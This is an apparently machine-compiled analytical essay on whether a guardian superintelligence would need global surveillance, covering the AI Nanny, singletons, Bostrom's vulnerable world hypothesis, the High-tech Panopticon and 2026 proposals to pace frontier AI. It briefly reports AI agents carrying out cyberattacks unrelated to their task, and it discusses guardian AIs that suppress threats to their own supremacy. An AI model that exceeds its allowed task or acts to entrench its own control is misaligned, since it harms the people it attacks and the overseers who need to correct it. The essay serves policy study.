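# Global surveillance as a precondition for preventing rival superintelligences and mass-destruction technologies

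## Guardians, rivals and the question of surveillance

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers on AI risk propose that the first such system, or a world authority equipped with one, should act as a guardian. Its only job would be to stop anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence or a weapon that could wreck civilization, and it would otherwise leave people alone.

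A guardian cannot block a project that it does not know about, and people who build forbidden technology usually hide it. Some supporters of a guardian accept that it would therefore have to watch nearly everything, from chips and laboratories to research papers and private messages. Critics answer that much narrower checks could be enough, and some add that a system for watching everyone is itself a catastrophe.

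### The basic terms

"Superintelligence" has recently gained a second meaning, as a name for AI in general. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, and the White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese government's version of the announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints beside the American one, uses "AI" instead. The literature on guardians keeps the older, much narrower meaning. Superintelligence in that sense may be near. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies, that the leading laboratories were "very close"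 to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

A rival superintelligence is one that somebody builds outside the guardian's control and that can defeat or escape the guardian. A second superintelligence that the guardian can switch off at will is therefore not a rival. Whether a newcomer is a rival also depends on the guardian's head start, because a guardian with a long one might contain a system that would have beaten the guardian's first version.

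Compute is the computing power, supplied mostly by specialized chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes up often in this debate because chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped and installed, which makes them easier to monitor than algorithms, which can be sent by email.

The usual definition of "weapon of mass destruction" goes back to a United Nations commission of 1948. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. Discussions of guardians concentrate on nuclear and biological weapons and on weapons not yet invented.

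A rival superintelligence might leave less time to intervene than a weapon does. A state can hold a nuclear weapon for decades without firing it, which gives other states time to bargain, threaten or inspect. A superintelligence, by contrast, might act on its own soon after it first runs. A guardian would therefore want to find the project while people are still building the system, which requires more capable surveillance than finding weapons does.

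### Where the idea of a guardian comes from

The idea predates the present AI boom. Around the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his long study of how to design a benevolent AI, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a "Sysop", short for system operator. This superintelligence would run the physical world roughly as an operating system runs a computer, and would refuse people only what harmed others against their will. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more modest system, the AI Nanny, a "powerful yet limited" general AI that would keep things on the planet under control while humans worked out how to build a much stronger one safely. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) describes it as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton" is a broader concept. It is a world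 order with a single decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A superintelligence, a world government or a dictator could fill that role, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require any of them to be limited or benevolent.

*Nanny AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, lists several features that Goertzel wanted in a limited guardian. Humans could prompt the Nanny to reinterpret its goals, and it would yield control to another AI at a predetermined time. It would also prevent any technological development that would hinder it. That power is broad and could extend to strong encryption and cheap ways to make chips at home, since both make hidden projects harder to find.

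The same entry records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully benevolent superintelligence. If they are right, a guardian would be little or no easier to build. Goertzel granted that a Nanny would carry risks but thought it might be a necessary evil. Their disagreement is about whether anyone could build a trustworthy guardian. Even a trustworthy guardian would have to find out what people are doing, so the question of surveillance would remain.

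### Surveillance, monitoring and verification

People who argue about this subject often use "surveillance" for activities that have rather little in common.

Mass surveillance of persons is the collection of information about what people across a whole population do, say and read, without prior suspicion of any of them. A tap on every telephone line is an example. People who run such a tap to find bomb-makers would also learn who is having an affair, who is ill and who plans to vote against the government.

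Monitoring of materials or facilities tracks things, and involves people only as their owners or handlers. For example, an inspector weighs the uranium at an enrichment plant, or a meter records how much power a data centre draws. Such monitoring can cover the whole planet without mass surveillance. An agency could watch every advanced chip factory on Earth without reading anyone's private correspondence.

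Verification is narrower still, and means checking that a particular party keeps a particular commitment. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in which the US government would require each AI company to spend at least, say, 70 percent of its compute on running models for outside users and at least 25 percent on safety research done in the open. That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, including secret work on stronger models. Auditors with access to the company's internals would check the split.

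An auditor would struggle to say whether a given experiment is safety research or a step towards a more capable model, since the two can look alike. Lifland and colleagues avoid this problem by having auditors check only that the company publishes all code and outputs from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to hide capabilities research in work it must publish, and outsiders would notice if it did so on a large scale. Auditors need to know much less under this rule than if they had to judge each experiment, so how much a verifier must see depends heavily on how the rule is written.

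Monitoring chips and companies also involves some monitoring of people. A register of chip sales contains the names of buyers, and auditors inside a company may read its staff's messages, which is surveillance by any ordinary standard. Still, monitoring a few thousand people who knew about the auditors when they took the job is very different from monitoring eight billion people who have not consented.

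The argument moves towards mass surveillance because narrower methods leave a gap. Verification applies to parties that have made a commitment, so it will not find a group that never signed anything. Monitoring materials can find such a group, but only if the group needs those materials. If a few people could build something catastrophic from ordinary equipment, without breaking a commitment or making unusual purchases, an authority that wanted to stop them beforehand might have little left to monitor except the people themselves. Much of the dispute depends on how many dangerous projects are like this, which is a factual question.

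### Three meanings of "precondition"

The claim that global surveillance is a precondition for preventing catastrophe can mean at least three things.

On the strictest reading, surveillance is logically necessary, meaning that we cannot consistently describe a world in which a guardian succeeds without it. A single coherent counterexample, however far-fetched, is enough to refute this.

On a second reading, global surveillance is necessary in practice. This means that, with the technology and institutions people have or could soon build, at least one arrangement offers an acceptable chance of success, and every such arrangement includes global surveillance.

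Or surveillance may be merely helpful. It improves the odds, and a guardian could manage without it.

To distinguish the last two, let *p* be the chance of success under the best workable arrangement that includes global surveillance, and *q* the chance under the best one that does not. Surveillance is helpful if *p* is greater than *q*. It is necessary in practice if *q* is below the lowest chance people will accept and *p* is not. If *p* is 99 percent and *q* is 95 percent, surveillance is helpful, but it is necessary in practice only if people won't accept 95 percent. People who expect a single failure to end civilization will require a very high chance of success.

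**Example: the hundred thousand chips**

Suppose that training a rival superintelligence takes 100,000 advanced chips in one building, which draws as much electricity as a small city. (The numbers are invented.) Would a guardian need mass surveillance of people to make sure that nobody does it?

A guardian does not logically need global surveillance to prevent a rival superintelligence, because it could own the only factories that make the necessary chips and refuse to sell them. Global surveillance is probably unnecessary in practice too, since sales records, power meters and inspections have a good chance of finding the data centre a rival would need. Surveillance would still help, because an intercepted message might expose a smuggling ring a year before the data centre is built.

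If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to build a rival superintelligence to 200, they could fit in a basement and be of a type that thousands of firms already own. Global surveillance would still not be logically necessary, since the guardian could in principle control every chip. But it may well become necessary in practice, because the sales records would be years out of date and the site would use only about as much electricity as a bakery.

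Two people could give opposite answers about whether surveillance is a precondition in this example and both be right, because they could read "precondition" differently. The strict reading is too easy to refute to deserve much attention. The weak reading, that surveillance would help a guardian, is very likely true but settles little, because many powers that nobody should give a guardian would also help it, such as the power to impose a curfew. The claim worth debating is that surveillance is necessary in practice, and the basement example shows that whether this is true can change from one decade to the next.

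### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years, mainly philosophers and futurists discussed this question. In 2026, the people who build the most advanced AI began to ask for a slower pace of development and for ways to check that everyone kept to it.

The AI company Anthropic wrote on June 4 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July more than a thousand employees of leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it essential to the letter's success that it asked for tools and not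 for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories wanted an international effort because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow improvements in their models' capabilities, though without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. His plan starts with outside evaluators embedded in each company, moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt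 at agreement with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

Governments were less receptive. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported that Trump had indicated no interest and that Beijing had dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". It also described the science of verification as being at an early stage, with what is technically possible not yet clear. Later that month the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count.

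Even the choice of what to measure is unsettled. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. No laboratory would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, and warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems, so a laboratory could in principle stay under the limit while its finished systems kept getting stronger.

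These proposals are requests for verification, mostly of a handful of companies whose locations are well known. None includes a guardian or mass surveillance. But a worldwide limit on AI would also have to hold against people who never agreed to it, and the companies' problem would then start to resemble the guardian's problem of preventing rivals anywhere in the world.

### The dispute

Some argue that a guardian could not reliably prevent rival superintelligences and weapons of mass destruction without watching nearly everything, because dangerous projects may be small and missing one could be fatal. Others argue that such projects leave traces that narrower methods can detect, or that the surveillance would be worse than the risk it removes. Some people see merit in both views. Amodei wants limits that outsiders can verify but also fears a "global totalitarian dictatorship" that uses AI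 to make everything anyone does or says accessible to the state, according to a critic's summary in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*.

This section begins with the case for surveillance, starting with Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. It then covers his picture of a world under constant recording and the claim that a guardian would need to see nearly everything. That claim depends on how well people can hide things, so the section reviews the history of secret nuclear and biological programmes, the traces a hidden AI project would leave, and the prospects for monitoring research, communications and the use of AI systems. It next considers ways to stop a threat without watching everyone. It then turns to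 the dangers of surveillance itself, including what a government could do with a finished system of total surveillance and what later governments have done with the systems they inherited. The section ends with technical designs meant to expose only violations, because how much harm surveillance would do depends on whether they work.

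## The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords whether a scientific society could survive or must destroy itself. The LessWrong wiki entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* presents his speech as a forerunner of the argument that Nick Bostrom published in 2019. Russell's remedy was to abolish war. Bostrom also considers technologies that would be dangerous even in a world at peace, because a few private individuals could use them, and this part of his argument leads to surveillance.

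### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Some inventions have ruined other civilizations, as European ships and weapons did in the Americas, but none has yet destroyed the civilization that invented it. Bostrom thinks this is luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

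To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb this way required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

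In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Perhaps the US government bans nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, but some of the expelled students guess the reason and foreign scientists discover the method independently. The government could instead try to confiscate all glass and batteries, though it would probably find the political will only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, cities are abandoned, police raid private homes, and people caught with banned materials are executed on the spot. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

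Nuclear weapons are hard to build because fissile material is hard to make, and this protects the world. Szilard had no way of knowing in 1933 how hard it would be. The difficulty has little to do with the energy the weapons release. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices. The American B83 bomb cost even less, about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including research and testing.

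### The wording of the hypothesis

Bostrom's formal statement is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi ...".

Devastation here means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or as a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In a population of 8 billion, 15 percent is 1.2 billion people, more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when a danger is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He argues that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it if nothing else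 could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the real-time surveillance and interception needed to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. The second is a limited capacity for global governance, since no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. The third is diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would use a civilization-destroying technology even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls this last group the "apocalyptic residual".

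Under the hypothesis, civilization could still in principle escape devastation by halting technological development, changing human motives, building very effective preventive policing or establishing strong global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two hold limited promise, and that a complete halt to invention would itself be a catastrophe. That leaves policing and governance. He includes surveillance in his definition of the policing gap, so anyone who accepts that definition also accepts that closing the gap means watching people.

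### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring about devastation. A more destructive technology can create this vulnerability even if it is harder to use. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that such a world would count as vulnerable. If those five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilization to end within a few years.

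In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". From the mid-1960s, each Cold War superpower had nuclear weapons, notably on submarines, that would survive an attack, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have suffered relatively little damage, and each side's fear of the other striking first could have started a war. A race to build superintelligence might also create this type of vulnerability.

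In Type 2b, a great many actors each have a reason to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that ordinary driving and heating would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3.

Type 0 is an accident. A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people who mean no harm go ahead with it because they have misjudged the danger. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing to the reaction.

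Monitoring individuals is central only to Type 1. An authority can usually punish polluters afterwards, and it hardly matters if a few get away with it. Domestic surveillance also does not remove a state's incentive to strike first. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control could make conflict between states worse, as it has in the past by helping governments tax, conscript and spread war propaganda.

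### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million of 8 billion people is 8,000. If each of them killed 150,000 people, they would reach his threshold for devastation, 1.2 billion deaths, without having to cooperate or even know of each other.

Not everyone who wanted to cause mass destruction would be able to. Suppose one person in a thousand has the training needed to build a weapon, and the training makes people neither more nor less likely to want destruction. Then 8 of the 8,000 people with the motive could build it. Eight people are too few to ruin civilization one city at a time. But if a single success would cause a pandemic that kills billions, and each of the eight independently has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸,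 or about 57 percent.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, for example through better mental health care, would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, ten, or ten thousand, and suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the range starts at a single attacker, the risk is then proportional to the logarithm of the number of people in the residual. Cutting that number from 8,000 to 4,000 lowers the risk by log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 percent.

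### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons might outweigh. The strength of this reason, he says, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He describes several ways in which both remedies could go wrong, including despotism, and does not say whether the reasons for them outweigh the reasons against.

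Critics sometimes treat Bostrom's paper as a plain endorsement of mass surveillance. A reader complained about this in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay that defends rapid technological progress against Bostrom. The comment says Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if there is a biotechnology that could kill billions in one malicious use. This is a little too generous to Bostrom, who also writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in the hands of individuals would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and doesn't limit this to biology.

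Bostrom's rule about the strength of the reason needs adjusting when surveillance is considered alone, because the hypothesis would be true if any of the four types of black ball were in the urn, but only Type 1 calls for monitoring everybody. Someone who thinks the hypothesis quite likely, but almost entirely because of arms races between states, has a strong reason to want better global governance and much less reason to want people monitored in their homes.

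### Do enough people want destruction?

Bostrom offers no data for his figure of one in a million, and critics suspect that the dangerous group is smaller. Most terrorists have some further goal, so governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and they may also be less competent and less well connected than other extremists. If so, the calculation above overstates the risk, because it assumed that the wish to destroy is unrelated to skill.

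The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda count against this objection. Both were well-resourced organizations that sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks both would probably have used them. He also includes people with less apocalyptic motives as potential users, such as extortionists, the deluded and those who just want to see what would happen. Two groups in a few decades do not show that there are 8,000 willing individuals, but one competent group would be enough for a pandemic weapon.

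The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He acknowledged that Bostrom's paper does not claim that the world is vulnerable. The hypothesis also does not depend on a trend, because a single discovery could suddenly make far more damage possible. A graph of the most powerful bomb in each year up to 1944 could not have been used to predict the atomic bombs of 1945. Hanson's objection is stronger against the argument that surveillance is needed because small groups are already becoming more dangerous.

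Surveillance might create enemies. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* (2024), Ćirković argues that totalitarianism produces a significant share of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If expanding surveillance becomes oppressive, it could radicalize more people, which would then seem to justify still more surveillance.

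The mechanism is believable, but there is little evidence for the size of its effect because the main case is fictional. Under Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning, if oppression doubled the residual from 8,000 to 16,000, the risk from Type-1 technologies would rise by only about 8 percent, and a tenfold increase would raise it by about a quarter. A surveillance system that stopped most attacks could easily offset that increase, but one that stopped few could leave the world slightly less safe as well as less free.

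### Can anyone look into the urn?

Ćirković thinks Bostrom relies too much on the picture of an urn, since nobody draws inventions blindly. Preventive policing deals with a dangerous technology after somebody has invented it, and he argues that it would make more sense to find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He therefore wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what a player must invent before something else becomes available. They could then assess the risks along each branch and, if necessary, suppress the most dangerous branches.

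Ćirković compares the general pessimism about restricting technology to a driver despairing over a broken-down car because it has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic doesn't know every part in detail, but knows which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. Researchers already have some tools for mapping technology in a similar way. They can analyse patents, survey experts and use "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physics permits and human scientists could plausibly build. Ćirković admits that a comprehensive map is still far off.

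He answers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map by saying that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. These examples don't help his case much, because Wright knew as much about flying machines as anyone alive and still misjudged what they would do. Mistakes like his would ruin a map of future technologies.

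Later in his paper, Bostrom drops the assumption that the draw is blind. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that strings might tie some of them together, so that pulling out one brings others with it. People could then slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he advises scientists not to work on laser isotope separation, because it could make uranium easier to enrich in a small facility. He and Ćirković disagree more about how far people can foresee which technologies will be dangerous than about whether they can foresee it at all.

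Foresight also helps people who are looking for a black ball. Nielsen points out that dangerous new weapons are rarely found by chance and usually come from a search guided by better understanding. A published list of the worst possibilities would be an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The bomb designer Ted Taylor once told a journalist that a crude nuclear weapon could be remarkably simple. He withheld the details, but a physicist who read the interview worked out a design. Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI similarly inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

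An excellent map could make monitoring much narrower, because an authority that knew which few lines of research were dangerous could leave the rest alone. Somebody would still have to check that nobody was pursuing the forbidden lines. Ćirković presents his proposal as an addition to Bostrom's policies and something to try before anyone resorts to a panopticon.

### Better defences and faster progress

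A technology's danger depends on what else exists when it arrives. Fire is a smaller threat to a city that has fire-resistant materials and a fire service, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity. Bostrom accepts this and describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his "easy nukes" scenario, the vulnerability would close once people could afford to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. He worries that a defence may come decades after the weapon, or never, and suspects that it may be impossible to build technology that protects against nuclear weapons.

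Defenders of rapid progress draw the opposite lesson from the same picture. They argue that if most dangers have a technological antidote, people should invent as quickly as possible to shorten the wait for one. For example, suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 10 and its antidote in year 30, with a 2 percent chance of devastation in each year between. The total risk is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If all research goes twice as fast, the two arrive in years 5 and 15, and the risk falls to about 18 percent.

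They add that pursuing many lines of research at once makes it more likely that the antidote will arrive no later than the danger, but this benefit seems small. If people make 100 inventions one at a time in random order, and one is a danger and another is its antidote, the danger has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If they make them in batches of ten, the antidote still has about a 45 percent chance of coming in a later batch than the danger.

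The argument for faster research depends on an antidote existing. If there isn't one, faster research only brings the devastation sooner. Nor does it protect against a Type 0 technology, which causes a disaster the moment somebody tries it. Faster research also doesn't speed up governments or treaties. Bostrom notes that international agreements can take decades, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

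He would rather change the order in which technologies arrive. In the example above, delaying only the dangerous technology by ten years reduces the risk as much as doubling the speed of everything. But it is hard to delay only the dangerous technology. Supporters of fast progress doubt that governments can tell dangerous research from protective research, and they expect a ban to hurt law-abiding users most. A ban on laser enrichment would stop companies that make fuel for power stations, but perhaps not a state that wants a bomb.

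### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He held this view implicitly for most of his life but now has doubts. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume it because it fitted the long period in which people could not do much damage.

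Nielsen illustrates how wrong the assumption could be with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire when their chemists learn to make oxygen and a strong spark, and the sand ignites. The fire would spread across the surface because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for ages without anyone suspecting it.

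No experiment could settle whether the hypothesis is true, because it covers all the technologies that people might ever invent, but the record so far is some evidence. *A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet. If every proportion of black balls from zero to one is equally likely at the outset, and *n* draws have all been safe, the chance that the next *m* will be safe is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of a black ball among the next few inventions is tiny, but if humanity has as many inventions ahead of it as behind it, the chance of drawing at least one is about 50 percent.

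Much of that figure comes from the starting assumption, which also implies a 50 percent chance that the first invention would be black. A more optimistic assumption would give a lower figure. The toy model also counts a ball as black only if it causes extinction. Nobody would survive to record such a draw, so the lack of one so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. This problem is less serious for Bostrom's own version, because an event that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. That no invention has yet caused one is at least mildly reassuring.

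## The high-tech panopticon

Suppose a Type-1 black ball has arrived. Somebody has published an easy way to destroy a city, and the ingredients are things people already have at home. Bostrom lists the measures a government could try and argues that each would fail in some cases of this kind, except monitoring people so closely that police can stop an attack while somebody is still preparing it.

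### The argument by elimination

Secrecy can delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but other people may discover it independently, so Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best. Scientists also have a poor record of keeping quiet. Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish work on nuclear fission, but others wanted to see their results in print or thought openness sacred. More recently, a public argument over whether to publish avian flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record could leave out successes, because a secret that scientists kept might never have come to light.

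Control of materials works against real nuclear weapons but would not work against the glass-and-battery bomb of "easy nukes".

Deterrence fails because the apocalyptic residual consists of people who would accept the punishment. Bostrom notes that deterrence would fail even if every attacker were certain to be caught.

One laboratory's caution achieves little if a less careful one does the same research a year later. Risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on it, and it may itself show people how to cause harm.

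Police could intercept an attack even if the method is publicly known, the ingredients are easy to get and the attacker can't be deterred. But if they don't know in advance who will attack, or how, they would have to watch everyone.

This argument shows that no other single measure works in every case, but not that the other measures fail in combination. Suppose that secrecy keeps a recipe from 90 percent of 8,000 would-be attackers and that control of materials stops 90 percent of the rest. Eighty attackers remain, as many as would get past a surveillance system that caught 99 percent of the 8,000. In the "easy nukes" scenario, secrecy and control of materials would each stop hardly anyone, so combining them would not help. The case for universal monitoring therefore depends on technologies that are easy to rediscover and need only ordinary materials.

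### From the tag to the arrest

Bostrom illustrates universal monitoring with what he calls the High-tech Panopticon. The name comes from a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the 18th century, where a guard could look into any cell without the prisoners knowing when. In Bostrom's version, software watches everyone all the time.

Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras that point in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video. AI software classifies the wearer's activity in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues in the recordings.

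If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a huge office complex staffed day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches the video and listens through headphones. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. Bostrom expects that only a small fraction of wearers would refuse to stop after repeated warnings, and that they could be arrested or penalized in another way.

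People may remove the tag only in places that already have enough sensors, which in this scenario include most buildings and vehicles. Encryption would not prevent surveillance, since the cameras could record what people type and what appears on their screens.

The scenario includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers. These measures limit what an officer sees, but the system still collects everything. Bostrom also mentions stricter designs that would require several independent parties to approve any use of the system.

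The chance of intercepting an attack depends on the weapon. Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from lawful activity. A team that spends a year growing a pathogen gives the police many chances to notice. If an attacker needs only two minutes with a battery and some glass, the drone may arrive too late even if the system detects the attacker immediately.

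### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost around $140, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 percent of world output. That was true only if output is measured at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poorer countries. In 2018, the year before he published, monitoring the world's population of about 7.6 billion at that price would have cost about $1.06 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output that year at $132.7 trillion at purchasing-power parity and $87.2 trillion at market exchange rates, so the monitoring would have cost 0.8 percent of the first figure and 1.2 percent of the second.

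Economic growth has since made the claim true on both measures. The IMF projects world output in 2026 of $126.3 trillion at market rates, or $222.8 trillion at purchasing-power parity. Spending $140 on each of 8.3 billion people would cost about 0.9 percent of output at market rates and 0.5 percent at purchasing-power parity. Market rates are probably the better guide for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity suits the wages of local officers.

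The $140 is a supposed future price, not an estimate of what the system would cost today. It works out at 1.6 cents an hour, which would have to cover the device, transmission, storage, analysis and staff. The figure is a yearly cost, but a 2019 press report, posted to a mailing list as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, treated it as the price of a tag, which would make the system look much cheaper. The burden would also vary widely between countries. One that produces $1,000 per person per year would have to spend 14 percent of its output on monitoring, unless richer countries paid.

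Bostrom thinks that at $140 the system would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. He thinks it might also encourage valuable practices that a lack of trust now inhibits. Constantin (2026), in *Xprize founder Peter Diamandis says humans behave better*, reports that two technology entrepreneurs, Diamandis and Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, likewise argue that global surveillance builds trust. As evidence that the public disagrees, Constantin points to cities that have covered cameras with trash bags. People may well behave better on camera, but they may do so out of fear of punishment rather than trust in one another. Bostrom also worries that people who feel permanently on the record would become guarded and conventional.

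### Why it would have to exist in advance

Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper, and that a few days later a popular blogger explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only days or hours to act. A reliable panopticon would take many years to build, and winning political support would take even longer, so it would have to exist before the discovery to help in this scenario.

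Bostrom considers building the surveillance system early and leaving most of it unused until an emergency, but he accepts that a finished system on standby could make tyranny more likely. He doubts that governments can wait for a clear warning and then cooperate. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A future warning could also be less clear than it was then. People might deny the danger, and officials might be unable to explain it without revealing how to cause it.

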